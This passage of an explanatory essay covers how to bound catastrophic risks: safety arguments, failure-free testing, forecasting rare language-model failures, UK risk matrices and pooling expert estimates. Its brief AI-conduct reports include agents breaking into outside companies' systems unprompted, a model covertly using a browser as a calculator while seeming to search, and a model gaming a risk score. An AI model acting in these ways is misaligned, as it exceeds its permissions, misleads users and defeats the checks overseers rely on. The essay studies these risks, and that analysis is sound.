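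Ord and colleagues estimated how small the risk from the LHC would have to be to be acceptable. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, and a disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, then the chance that the safety argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is, must be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the chance of a flaw were only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent, and they thought nobody had justified a value that low. One could answer that a flawed safety argument doesn't create a hazard. Black holes would still have to form, persist and grow quickly, so a figure well below 0.15 percent seems defensible on common sense, even if it can't be proved. Ord and colleagues were still right that someone should have argued for such a figure.

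The best-known safety argument that held up is from the Manhattan Project. In 1942 its scientists considered whether an atomic explosion could start a self-sustaining nuclear reaction in the atmosphere. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* recounts that Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that such reactions could not release energy faster than the air would dissipate it. The Trinity test went ahead in 1945.

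The outcome is weak evidence that the argument was reliable, because an argument with a 1 in 10 chance of being wrong would also have held nine times out of ten. Nuclear weapons designers with another decade of experience later underestimated the yield of Castle Bravo by a factor of two to four. An error of that size ruins a yield prediction but can leave a safety argument intact if the margin is wide enough, so the margin deserves as much attention as the conclusion.

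### What failure-free tests can show

Testing avoids some of these problems because it needs no theory of how the system works. Its weakness is the number of trials. If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that is still compatible with a clean record at 95 percent confidence, set that chance to 5 percent:

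(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

| Failure probability to rule out | Failure-free trials needed | Time, at one hour per trial |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 342 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342,000 years |

For the developer in the release example, one trial is a whole year after release. Showing directly that the yearly probability of catastrophe is below 1 in 1,000 would take 3,000 such years without one. By the same rule, fifteen years of running a collider without a disaster would limit the yearly probability only to about 1 in 5. The cosmic-ray argument in effect counts natural collisions as trials, which makes n much larger.

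In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini examined whether evidence can support claims of software failure rates around one in a billion per hour, the level that aviation regulators associate with catastrophic failures. Suppose an assessor starts by treating every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n trials without failure, her probability that the next n will also be free of failure is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), barely more than a half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has about even odds of lasting another 1,000. To claim a rate of one in a billion after a test of feasible length, she must have largely believed the claim before the test began. Littlewood and Strigini found that other kinds of evidence could not justify such claims either. Running several separately written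 versions of a program, for example, does not help enough, because separate teams tend to make mistakes in the same places.

Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Bloomfield, Littlewood and colleagues developed in a 2011 paper, makes use of prior belief without demanding too much of it. An assessor might say only that she is 90 percent sure the failure probability is no higher than 10⁻⁶. The method then assumes the worst about everything she has left open. Before any tests, the worst case is that the remaining 10 percent belongs to a system that always fails, which makes the probability of failure on the next trial about 0.1. (This is the formula for flawed arguments with P(X | not A) set to 1.)

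A system that always fails would fail its first test, so failure-free tests quickly rule out the worst possibilities. After 1,000 of them, the most damaging possibility left is a failure probability of about 1 in 1,000, and the overall probability of failure on the next trial is at most about 4 in 100,000. After 40,000, that limit falls to about 2 in a million. This is far lower than a clean record alone could justify, but the improvement comes from the assessor's 90 percent, which needs its own evidence.

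All these calculations assume that the trials resemble real use. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines reliability as the probability that a model completes its next n tasks without failure when the tasks come from a stated distribution. If users bring different tasks, the model's reliability changes.

### Extrapolating to rare AI outputs

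AI developers can run far more trials than aircraft makers can. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took real conversations with an earlier model, had a new model write the next reply, and counted the cases of misbehaviour. Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of the model using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search the web, but later found 35.2.

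This method usually misses much rarer failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million, yet a billion conversations would contain about 100 of them. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) notes that ordinary sampling almost always gives an estimate of zero whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

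Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information out of each test query. They measure how likely the model is to give a harmful output, even if it doesn't give one in the test. They convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores. Among the most dangerous queries, the logarithm of the fraction of queries that exceed a score tends to fall along a straight line:

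log(fraction above ψ) = aψ + b

Once a and b are fitted, setting the fraction to 1/n and solving for ψ gives a forecast for the most dangerous of n queries.

When the researchers used 900 queries about making dangerous substances to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for this task, the figure was 72 percent, and 34 percent of the forecasts were too low. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but going from 1,000 to a billion is six orders of magnitude. They never checked an extrapolation of more than three, and the fitted line may not hold beyond that.

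*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows when this extrapolation fails. The line must stay straight out to the scale of deployment, and the test set must include the most dangerous kinds of query. If one of those kinds is too rare to appear in the test set but common enough to appear in deployment, the forecast can be far too low. Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, scoring each by the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models.

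Small changes in a query can greatly change the probability of failure. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that Microsoft's Phi-4 had a 5 in a trillion chance of answering one demeaning request harmfully. The estimate for a rewording with much the same meaning was 1.5 in 1,000, more than eight orders of magnitude higher. Failures cluster even in arithmetic. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that 82 percent of one model's errors on a type of word problem occurred when a particular fraction in the problem was 2/7. A test set without that fraction would have made the model look several times more reliable than it was.

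To fix this, Schwarzer and Niekum retrain the model so that its worst failures follow the line. Retraining cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in a game where the model had to protect a password. They retrained only models of up to 8 billion parameters. They also warn that a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer.

Another option is importance sampling, which deliberately makes failures common and then corrects the estimate to account for this. Angell and colleagues drew answers from a deliberately unsafe version of a model and weighted each by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. Kim and colleagues concentrated their sampling on error-prone problems and needed up to 156 times fewer runs.

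Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, instead break a rare event into a chain of more common ones, each more severe than the last, and multiply their conditional probabilities. Six steps, each with a probability of 1 in 10, give one in a million. Their estimates varied substantially with the distribution of prompts, and they caution against reading these estimates as failure rates in real use. A very small probability obtained this way is again a P(X | A), where A includes the assumption that users will write prompts like the ones in the test, and people who want to misuse the system have good reason to write different ones.

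## Risk registers and risk matrices

Organisations usually record estimates like these in a risk register, a list of hazards with a likelihood and an impact for each. Many then plot the entries on a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other. The UK's National Risk Register is a useful example because the government publishes its scales. It is the public version of a classified assessment. The July 2026 edition covers 95 risks, according to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

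### How the UK register works

Each entry in the UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2025) describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", meaning the worst plausible form of the risk after assessors have discounted highly unlikely variations. Officials then estimate the chance that the scenario will occur at least once within five years for accidents and natural hazards, or within two years for malicious risks such as terrorism, because these can change faster.

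Choosing the scenario can matter more than scoring it. The 2025 register puts the accidental release of a dangerous pathogen from a laboratory in the lowest likelihood band, with an impact of only 2 out of 5. Lipsitch and Inglesby were estimating the chance that such an accident would kill millions, which could not score a 2, so the register's scenario must stop well short of a pandemic. Before the scoring starts, someone has to decide whether a pandemic is a "highly unlikely variation" of a laboratory accident, and Fouchier and his critics disagreed about that likelihood by more than seven orders of magnitude.

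The scores run from 1 to 5. The 2026 guide uses the same five likelihood bands as the 2025 edition, which also gives these examples of impact:

| Score | Likelihood within the period | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

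The likelihood and impact scales are both logarithmic. Each step up the likelihood scale multiplies the likelihood by about five, and each step up the impact scale multiplies deaths by about five and the cost by ten. Officials score seven kinds of impact, including harm to essential services and the environment, and combine the scores into one number. This sets a rough exchange rate between lives and money, since more than 1,000 deaths get the same score as a loss of tens of billions of pounds.

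The top band starts at only 1 in 4 because everything on the list is fairly unlikely. The three middle bands cover the range from 1 in 500 to 1 in 4, and every probability below 1 in 500 falls in the bottom band.

The two periods make risks harder to compare. A 2 percent chance over two years is about 1 percent a year, but a 2 percent chance over five years is about 0.4 percent a year, and both score 3. An AI system that could cause a disaster either by accident or through misuse would need two entries with different periods. For malicious risks, officials also use standard phrases from intelligence work, in which "remote chance" means 0 to 5 percent, a range that covers the three lowest bands.

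Officials rate their confidence in each score according to the quality of the evidence, the assumptions behind it and outside events that could change it. As the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) explains, they show the uncertainty on each risk's own page as lines extending from a dot, but the main matrix shows only the risk's number in a box. For some sensitive risks, even the choice of box is based on an average over a group of related risks, and may not match any of them.

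### The release decision on the matrix

In the release example, the loss of 1 trillion dollars gets the top impact score. The three lowest estimates (0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01 percent) all fall in the lowest likelihood band, and the fourth, 1 percent, falls on the line between the second and third bands. The register would use a five-year period for an accident, but the probability is the same over five years as over one if the safeguards arrive after the first year and remove the danger.

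The break-even probability, 0.1 percent, is also in the lowest band, so a mark in that box doesn't show whether the developer should release or wait. With the loss fixed at 1 trillion dollars, the expected loss inside the box runs from 1 million dollars at the lowest estimate to almost 2 billion at the top of the band. That range includes the 1 billion dollars the developer would gain from early release.

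The box covers an even wider range of expected losses if the size of the loss can vary, because the top impact score has no upper limit. Suppose that score starts at about 10 billion dollars. A one-in-a-million chance of losing 10 billion dollars then shares a box with a nearly 0.2 percent chance of losing 1 trillion. The first has an expected loss of 10,000 dollars, and the second has one about 200,000 times as large.

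Uncertainty lines would help only a little. A line covering the four analysts' estimates, which span four orders of magnitude, would start in the lowest band and end at the edge of the third. A line for a hazard whose probability was known to be between 0.1 and 1 percent, a range of one order of magnitude, would start and end in the same places.

Adding five bands, each covering probabilities a fifth of those in the band above, would help a good deal by extending the scale below one in a million. The three lowest estimates and the break-even probability would then each have their own band. But officials would have to choose between bands at probabilities that testing can rarely confirm, and a precise-looking position could suggest that they knew more than they did.

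### Cox's critique

Tony Cox's 2008 article *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* showed that such problems are general. According to a 2018 summary by Julian Talbot, a risk practitioner who defends matrices, Cox found that they can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Cox suggested that the fraction could be below 10 percent for a typical matrix. One cause is range compression, in which very different risks get the same rating, as in the box that holds the release.

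A matrix can also reverse the order of two risks. Suppose an organisation uses the UK bands and ranks its hazards by multiplying the two scores:

| Hazard | Probability | Loss | Scores | Product | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9% | £9 billion | 2 and 4 | 8 | £81 million |
| B | 6% | £150 million | 4 and 3 | 12 | £9 million |

Hazard B ranks higher than A, though its expected loss is a ninth as large. Adding the scores would suit logarithmic scales better, but B would still score higher, by 7 to 6. The AI release does even worse under multiplication. If its chance of catastrophe were 0.15 percent, it would score only 5, less than half of B's score, even though its expected loss would be 1.5 billion dollars.

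Cox's harshest finding was that a matrix can do worse than chance. The blog Eight to Late (2009) explains that this can happen when probability and impact are negatively correlated, so that likelier hazards tend to be less harmful. For example, a simple matrix might split probability at 50 percent and loss at £500 million, and rate a hazard "high" if both are above the line, "medium" if one is and "low" if neither is. Suppose the probability and the loss in billions of pounds add up to 0.75 for every hazard on the list. A 55 percent chance of losing £200 million is then rated medium, with an expected loss of £110 million. A 37.5 percent chance of losing £375 million is rated low but has a larger expected loss, about £141 million.

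Every hazard on the line that is rated low has an expected loss of at least £125 million, and every hazard rated medium has a smaller one. The matrix therefore ranks every pair with different ratings in the wrong order, while tossing a coin would get half of them right.

Eight to Late argues that negative correlations between frequency and severity are common, since many organisations face a mixture of frequent small problems and rare large ones. The UK register probably isn't an extreme case, because the entries in its 2025 edition occupy most of the 25 boxes instead of lining up along a diagonal.

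### What matrices are good for

Julian Talbot accepts that risk matrices have many limitations and can mislead, especially when the people using them are inexperienced, biased or pursuing an agenda. But he values them because they present complicated information concisely and help workshops get results quickly. He also criticizes Cox's article for using a poor table of consequences and for grouping probabilities without properly describing each level.

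Officials are less likely to misunderstand each other if a score of 3 is defined as 1 to 5 percent within five years than if it is defined only as "possible". But even clear numerical limits can't prevent range compression or reversed rankings. The example with hazards A and B used the UK's bands, which have such limits.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) discusses 24 problems and recommends replacing matrices with fully quantitative methods. That seems right for the release decision, because the developer needs to compare a probability with 1 in 1,000, and converting that probability to a score only loses information.

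The argument is weaker for a national register. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* describes the register as a planning tool and not a prediction. Many disasters share consequences, such as mass casualties or the loss of power, and the government builds general capabilities for handling them whatever the cause. An emergency medical team that would be useful in ten disasters may be worth paying for even if officials have misjudged the likelihood of one of them.

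### Hazards that registers leave out

Other critics worry more about hazards that never enter a register. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue that ranking risks by likelihood fails for hazards as new as advanced AI. They write that the UK's classified assessment excludes emerging risks that are beyond a two-year horizon or have a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 years. To support this criticism, they cite *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, a 2021 report by a House of Lords committee, and a 2018 article by David Blagden.

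Official documents only partly support their description. The two-year period applies only to malicious risks. The five-year period for other risks was already in the 2023 register, which drew on an assessment completed in 2022, so the older sources may describe an earlier rule. A floor of 1 in 100,000 doesn't appear in the published method. The lowest band is "below 0.2%", although discounting highly unlikely variations could have the same effect as a stated floor.

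A minimum probability for listing would be awkward for a disputed hazard. In the release example, a minimum of 1 in 100,000 a year would exclude the hazard on the lowest estimate and include it on the two highest, and the second-lowest estimate is exactly at the minimum. Officials would have to decide which analyst to believe before they could list the hazard, even though one reason for listing it is to get the disagreement examined.

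Listing a hazard on a register does not guarantee that a government is prepared for it, either. Mengesha and colleagues point out that an influenza pandemic topped the UK register from 2008 to 2020, but that preparations did not account for the spread of COVID-19 by people without symptoms. The government had assumed that a plan for influenza would largely work for other respiratory diseases.

AI first appeared in the register in 2023, according to Tech Monitor's *AI, cybersecurity and drone attack threats pinpointed* (2023). Darren Jones, then an opposition MP, complained that it was "barely mentioned". Jones, by then a minister, presented the 2026 edition to Parliament, which still classed AI as a "chronic" risk, meaning a long-term challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. The matrix omits chronic risks, which the government covers separately in its *Chronic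 Risks Analysis* (July 2025). That document uses future scenarios, on the grounds that probabilistic assessment is less effective for such problems.

In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis replied in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the register already referred to AI as a chronic risk. He added that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology kept a separate AI risk register, which included loss-of-control scenarios.

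"Chronic" reasonably describes a slow change such as growing dependence on AI, but it does not fit a catastrophe within a year of a release. By October 2026, AI agents had broken into outside companies' computer systems without anyone telling them to. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that the government promised to prepare for serious incidents involving autonomous AI, which sounds much more like planning for an acute risk. A policy specialist at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, objected that the announcement contained no timetable or obligation on developers.

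AI would be hard to place on the matrix. Experts in the Delphi study described earlier, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), put the chance of a catastrophe within five years at 10 percent or more for 18 of the 24 categories of AI risk. A 10 percent chance of losing over 100 billion dollars would go in the same box as the next pandemic, which the 2026 guide rates at 5 to 25 percent. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament estimated about 2 percent by 2100, which at a constant rate is about 0.13 percent over five years and belongs in the lowest band. The two groups were estimating different events, and neither estimate was specific to the UK, so officials would first have to write a scenario.

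### An entry for a deeply uncertain hazard

Mengesha and colleagues would rather have governments plan around the capabilities they need in a crisis than around likelihoods. A register could also simply record more about the hazards it finds hardest to score. An entry for the release might look like this, with invented reasons for the disagreement:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event and period | The system causes a loss of about 1 trillion dollars in the year after release |
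| Interval | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻²; four analysts, each confident, at 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻² |
| Probability that would change the decision | 10⁻³ |
| Reasons for the width | The highest estimate assumes that criminals can remove the system's existing restrictions; the others assume that they can't |
| Evidence that would narrow it | An attempt by independent specialists to remove the restrictions |
| Owner | A named person, with a date for the next review |

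The register should list each analyst's estimate next to the interval, because the interval alone could equally describe one unsure analyst. It should also explain why the interval is wide, so that readers can tell whether the analysts disagree about the system, about the people who might misuse it, or only about the definition of a catastrophe.

The break-even probability helps the owner choose which evidence to pay for. If a test lowered the highest estimate from 10⁻² to 5 × 10⁻⁴, all four analysts' estimates would favor release.

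In the UK system, the department that owns a risk also assesses its likelihood and impact, and outside experts then challenge the assessment. That challenge matters most when the owner has a stake in the answer, as Fouchier did when he estimated the risk from his own laboratory. A developer could reduce this conflict of interest by assigning the risk register entry to someone who isn't responsible for releasing the product on time.

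## Combining several estimates into one number

The register entry keeps all four analysts' estimates of the AI release, but an expected-value calculation needs one probability to compare with the break-even figure of 1 in 1,000. Statisticians use the term "pooling" for combining several people's probabilities into one. Several pooling methods are reasonable, and in this case they lead to opposite decisions.

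| Method | Pooled probability | Expected value of releasing now, compared with waiting | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 2.5 × 10⁻³ (1 in 400) | −1.5 billion dollars | Wait |
| Geometric mean | 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ (1 in 18,000) | +944 million dollars | Release |
| Median | 5.5 × 10⁻⁵ (1 in 18,000) | +945 million dollars | Release |

The arithmetic mean is the sum of the estimates divided by four. The geometric mean is the fourth root of their product. Its exponent is the average of the estimates' exponents, (−6 − 5 − 4 − 2) / 4 = −4.25, which gives 5.6 × 10⁻⁵. The median is halfway between the two middle estimates. Many forecasters average log-odds instead, where the odds are p / (1 − p) and a probability of 1 in 100 becomes odds of 1 to 99. For small probabilities the odds and the probability are almost equal, so this method also gives 5.6 × 10⁻⁵.

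If the three lower estimates had all been zero, the arithmetic mean would still be 1 in 400. Suppose the developer chooses a weight for the highest estimate and splits the remaining weight equally among the other three. With a weighted arithmetic mean, it should wait if the highest estimate's weight is above about 10 percent; with a weighted geometric mean, the threshold is two thirds.

### What each average assumes

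The arithmetic mean is correct if exactly one analyst is right and each is equally likely to be the one. The overall probability is then the sum of the four estimates, each multiplied by its one-in-four chance of being right. The result, 1 in 400, is the probability to act on before finding out whose estimate is right, even though it falls outside all four analysts' error margins.

In the register entry, the analyst with the highest estimate assumed that criminals could remove the system's restrictions, and the other three assumed that they couldn't. Only one of those assumptions can be true, so an arithmetic mean is appropriate, but equal weights probably aren't. Equal weights imply a 25 percent chance that criminals will succeed, only because one analyst in four assumed it. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* warns that the fraction of experts who give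 an estimate may not match the probability that it is correct. The developer would do better to ask security specialists how likely criminals are to succeed, and wait if the answer is above about 10 percent. If nobody can estimate that probability, the developer could keep the estimates separate and use a decision rule that works with the whole set.

Averaging log-odds makes sense if the estimates are noisy readings of one quantity, like four thermometers in the same room. Suppose each analyst's log-odds equal the true log-odds plus an error, and the errors are independent and follow the same bell curve centered on zero. Then the average is the best estimate. Errors that build up by multiplication, like those in the influenza dispute, could roughly fit this pattern if each analyst's errors are independent of the others'.

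Forecasters have argued about the two methods online. The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the arithmetic mean partly because decisions depend on probabilities and not on their logarithms. The release example supports this, since averaging the four expected values in the first section's table gives −1.5 billion dollars, the same as the expected value at the arithmetic mean.

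One commenter replied that averaged log-odds and medians far outperformed the arithmetic mean in the cases he cared about. Another said that both methods consistently beat the arithmetic mean on yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, a forecasting website. The second commenter had also run a simulation in which experts saw the same accumulating evidence at different times. Averaged log-odds did better there because the more extreme forecasts tended to come from experts who had seen more of the evidence.

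That evidence is good for ordinary forecasting questions, but it is little help in choosing between 1 in 400 and 1 in 18,000. If no catastrophe occurs, a forecast of 1 in 400 has a squared error of about 6 in a million, too small to affect anyone's average score. An extreme estimate of safety may also come from an analyst who overlooked something rather than one who noticed more.

The best pooling method also depends on how forecasts are scored. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* pairs each scoring rule with the pooling method that gives the best guaranteed result under it. It pairs squared error with the arithmetic mean and the logarithmic score with averaged log-odds. Neither score measures what the developer has at stake, because the developer gains or loses money in proportion to p.

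Two examples from the replies show that the estimates alone aren't enough to decide how to combine them. In the first, nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth puts it at 1 in 10. The arithmetic mean is about 1 in 100, which is absurd. In the second, ten people estimate the chance that someone will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence. Nine say 1 in 100 million, based on the sequence's length, and the tenth says 1 in 10 after finding the sequence in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19. The estimates are the same as in the lottery example, but this time the tenth person is right.

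### What the rules preserve

Linear pooling, which means taking a weighted arithmetic mean, respects marginalisation: adding up the probabilities of detailed outcomes and then pooling gives the same answer as pooling first and then adding. Averaging log-odds lacks this property. *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes three experts and three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen, where averaging the log-odds gives each outcome 32.5 percent, or 97.5 percent in total. One can rescale the figures to add up to 100 percent, as a commenter suggested, but then the pooled answer to one question depends on which other questions the experts were asked.

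The effect can be much larger for rare events. Suppose two analysts both put the chance of catastrophe at about 1 in 100. The first attributes nearly all of it to accidents and puts misuse at 1 in a million, and the second does the reverse. If the developer pools only their totals, every method gives about 1 in 100. If the developer instead takes the geometric mean for each outcome (accident, misuse and no catastrophe) and rescales the results to sum to 1, each cause gets about 1 in 10,000. The total chance of catastrophe is then about 1 in 5,000, one-fiftieth of either analyst's estimate, because they disagree about the cause.

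Logarithmic pooling, which covers averaged log-odds and their rescaled version for several outcomes, has a different advantage: when everyone receives the same new evidence, updating before or after pooling gives the same result. Suppose a warning sign appears that is 1,000 times more likely if a catastrophe is on the way. Averaging the log-odds then gives 5.3 percent in either order. The arithmetic mean gives 25 percent if the four analysts update first, but 72 percent if the developer pools their estimates before updating.

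Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, point out that when the order matters, someone who controls the release of information can manipulate the result. But the gap between 25 and 72 percent exists only because the weights stayed equal after the warning. The warning is also evidence about which analyst was right. If the developer updates the weights to reflect this, the most worried analyst's weight rises from 25 to 78 percent, and the arithmetic mean is 72 percent in either order.

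Dietrich and List explain that none of the standard rules preserves independence unless one person's opinion decides everything. Suppose one analyst thinks each of two safeguards has a 1 in 10 chance of failing, another thinks 1 in 1,000, and both treat the failures as independent. The arithmetic mean for each safeguard is about 5 percent, and multiplying the two means gives a 0.26 percent chance that both fail. The analysts' figures for a double failure are 1 in 100 and 1 in a million, which average 0.5 percent. A developer who pools the estimates for each step of an accident and then multiplies the results can therefore get a lower figure than one who pools the analysts' final estimates.

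Dietrich and List conclude that linear pooling can be defended as a fair compromise, but not as the best use of the evidence. That seems too strong for cases like the release, where the analysts' assumptions exclude each other and the arithmetic mean follows from the ordinary rules of probability. They favour geometric pooling when everyone has the same information. When each person has separate private information, they recommend multiplying, because several independent reasons for worry should add up to more worry than any one of them:

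Pooled odds = starting odds × (odds₁ / starting odds) × (odds₂ / starting odds) × …

The starting odds are those that all the analysts would have given before seeing their private evidence. If the four release estimates came from entirely separate evidence and shared starting odds of 1 in 1,000, the pooled probability would be about 1 in 100 million. With starting odds of 1 in 100,000, it would be about 1 in 100. Few groups could agree on the starting odds of an unprecedented event closely enough to use this formula. It is safer for the analysts to share their evidence before anyone pools their estimates.

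### When one analyst says zero

If the most optimistic analyst lowers their estimate from 10⁻⁶ to zero, the arithmetic mean and the median hardly change. The geometric mean falls to zero, which would imply that the developer should release no matter how large the possible loss. Averaging log-odds has the same problem, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Dietrich and List avoid it by requiring everyone to give every possible outcome a probability above zero.

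That requirement doesn't help much against figures that are merely tiny. If the optimist said 10⁻¹² instead of 10⁻⁶, the geometric mean would fall from 1 in 18,000 to about 1 in 560,000. For the influenza laboratory, Lipsitch and Inglesby's highest figure is about 1 in 1,000, and Fouchier's is 1 in 33 billion. The geometric mean of the two is about 1 in 6 million, and the arithmetic mean is about 1 in 2,000. An analyst who wants a project to go ahead can lower a geometric mean as far as she likes, while one who wants to stop it can raise an arithmetic mean nearly as much with a single high estimate.

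A better way to handle tiny estimates is to adjust each one, before pooling, for the chance that the argument behind it is flawed. With the values from Ord and colleagues' example, this raises an estimate of zero to 10⁻⁶, which returns the geometric mean almost to its original value.

### One person's wide uncertainty

A single analyst may also need to reduce a wide range to one number. Suppose her uncertainty about log₁₀ p follows a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, measured in orders of magnitude. Her median for p is 10ᵐ, but a decision based on expected value uses her mean for p, which is higher because moving up one order of magnitude adds far more to p than moving down one subtracts.

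To find the mean, write x for log₁₀ p and k for ln 10, about 2.303, so that p = eᵏˣ. The bell curve is proportional to e raised to the power −(x − m)² / 2s². Multiplying it by p adds kx to the exponent, and completing the square gives:

−(x − m)² / 2s² + kx = −(x − m − ks²)² / 2s² + km + k²s² / 2

The first term on the right is the same bell curve moved up by ks², so its total area hasn't changed. The remaining terms don't depend on x, and they give the mean:

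Mean of p = eᵏᵐ × e^(k²s²/2) = 10ᵐ × 10^(ks²/2)

The mean is therefore ks² / 2 orders of magnitude above the median, or about 1.15s². She is 95 percent sure that p does not exceed the 95th percentile, which is 1.645s orders of magnitude above the median.

| s | Mean ÷ median | 95th percentile ÷ median |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 6.6 |
| 1 | 14 | 44 |
| 1.43 | about 225 | about 225 |
| 2 | 40,000 | 1,950 |

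An analyst whose median is 1 in 10,000 should wait if s is 1, because her mean is then about 1 in 700. Her median alone would seem to favour release.

The two right-hand columns are equal when 1.15s² = 1.645s, at s ≈ 1.43. When s is above 1.43, a limit on the mean is stricter than the same limit on the 95th percentile, so a regulator who sets a limit has to state which of the two it applies to.

The formula does not cap probabilities at 1, so it can give an impossible mean. With a median of 1 in 10,000 and s = 2, the mean is about 4. Counting every value above 1 as exactly 1 lowers it to about 0.04. This also changes the value of s at which the mean overtakes the 95th percentile. With a median of 1 in a million, that happens at s ≈ 1.5, and with a median of 1 in 10,000 it never does.

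The difference between mean and median also matters when the developer treats the four analysts as noisy instruments. Their exponents have a standard deviation of 1.7, so the average of the four has a standard error of half that. Using 0.85 as s in the formula raises the pooled probability from 1 in 18,000 to about 1 in 2,600. The developer should still release, but four readings are too few to measure the noise well. If the true standard deviation of the analysts' errors were 2.1, the mean would be just above 1 in 1,000. So even when averaging log-odds is justified, the result is too low to use directly in an expected-value calculation.

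A mean that is right for one year can also mislead over many. If the danger from the release recurred every year for 300 years, applying the mean of 1 in 400 to each year would give a 53 percent chance of catastrophe. Calculating the 300-year chance from each analyst's estimate and then averaging the results gives about 25 percent. The lower figure is correct if one analyst is right throughout, because each safe year makes the highest estimate less believable.

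### Weighting by track record

Equal weights also ignore any evidence about who judges well. Roger Cooke's "classical model", which dates from the late 1980s, measures how well each expert judges by using calibration questions, whose answers the experts don't know but the organisers know or will learn. One panel had to estimate how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested positive for salmonella in 2016, and the answer was 200. Experts typically give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each quantity.

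*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) describes the two scores that set each expert's weight. The first, statistical accuracy, is roughly the probability that an expert's misses would be at least as bad as they were if her ranges were sound. If seven of ten correct answers fell outside her 90 percent ranges, that probability would be about 1 in 110,000. The second score rewards narrow ranges. The expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and anyone whose statistical accuracy is below a cutoff gets no weight.

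*Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* (Colson and Cooke) found that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate. To test performance weights fairly, the researchers set them using 80 percent of the calibration questions and scored the combined estimates on the rest. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. A later update, *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020), found that they did better in 42 of 49. If the two methods were equally good, that would happen by chance about twice in 10 million tries.

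Most of the gain came from narrower ranges. On the held-back questions, accuracy scores averaged 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food* reports the same trade-off. Narrower ranges are useful for estimating food poisoning, but they are not worth a less reliable upper end when estimating a possible catastrophe.

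The classical model averages whole probability distributions, and Cooke and colleagues warn against averaging percentiles instead. If one expert's 90 percent range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the endpoints gives 5 to 6, which neither expert believes. Taking the geometric mean causes a similar problem when two confident analysts estimate 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻², because the result is 10⁻⁴, a value both have ruled out.

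Performance weighting can also give a few people most of the weight. In *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, two of the nine participants received 93 percent of it. In the release example, the most worried analyst needs only about 10 percent of the weight to change the decision. A poor score on a dozen calibration questions could reduce her weight to zero, and the developer would then release.

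### Discussion before pooling

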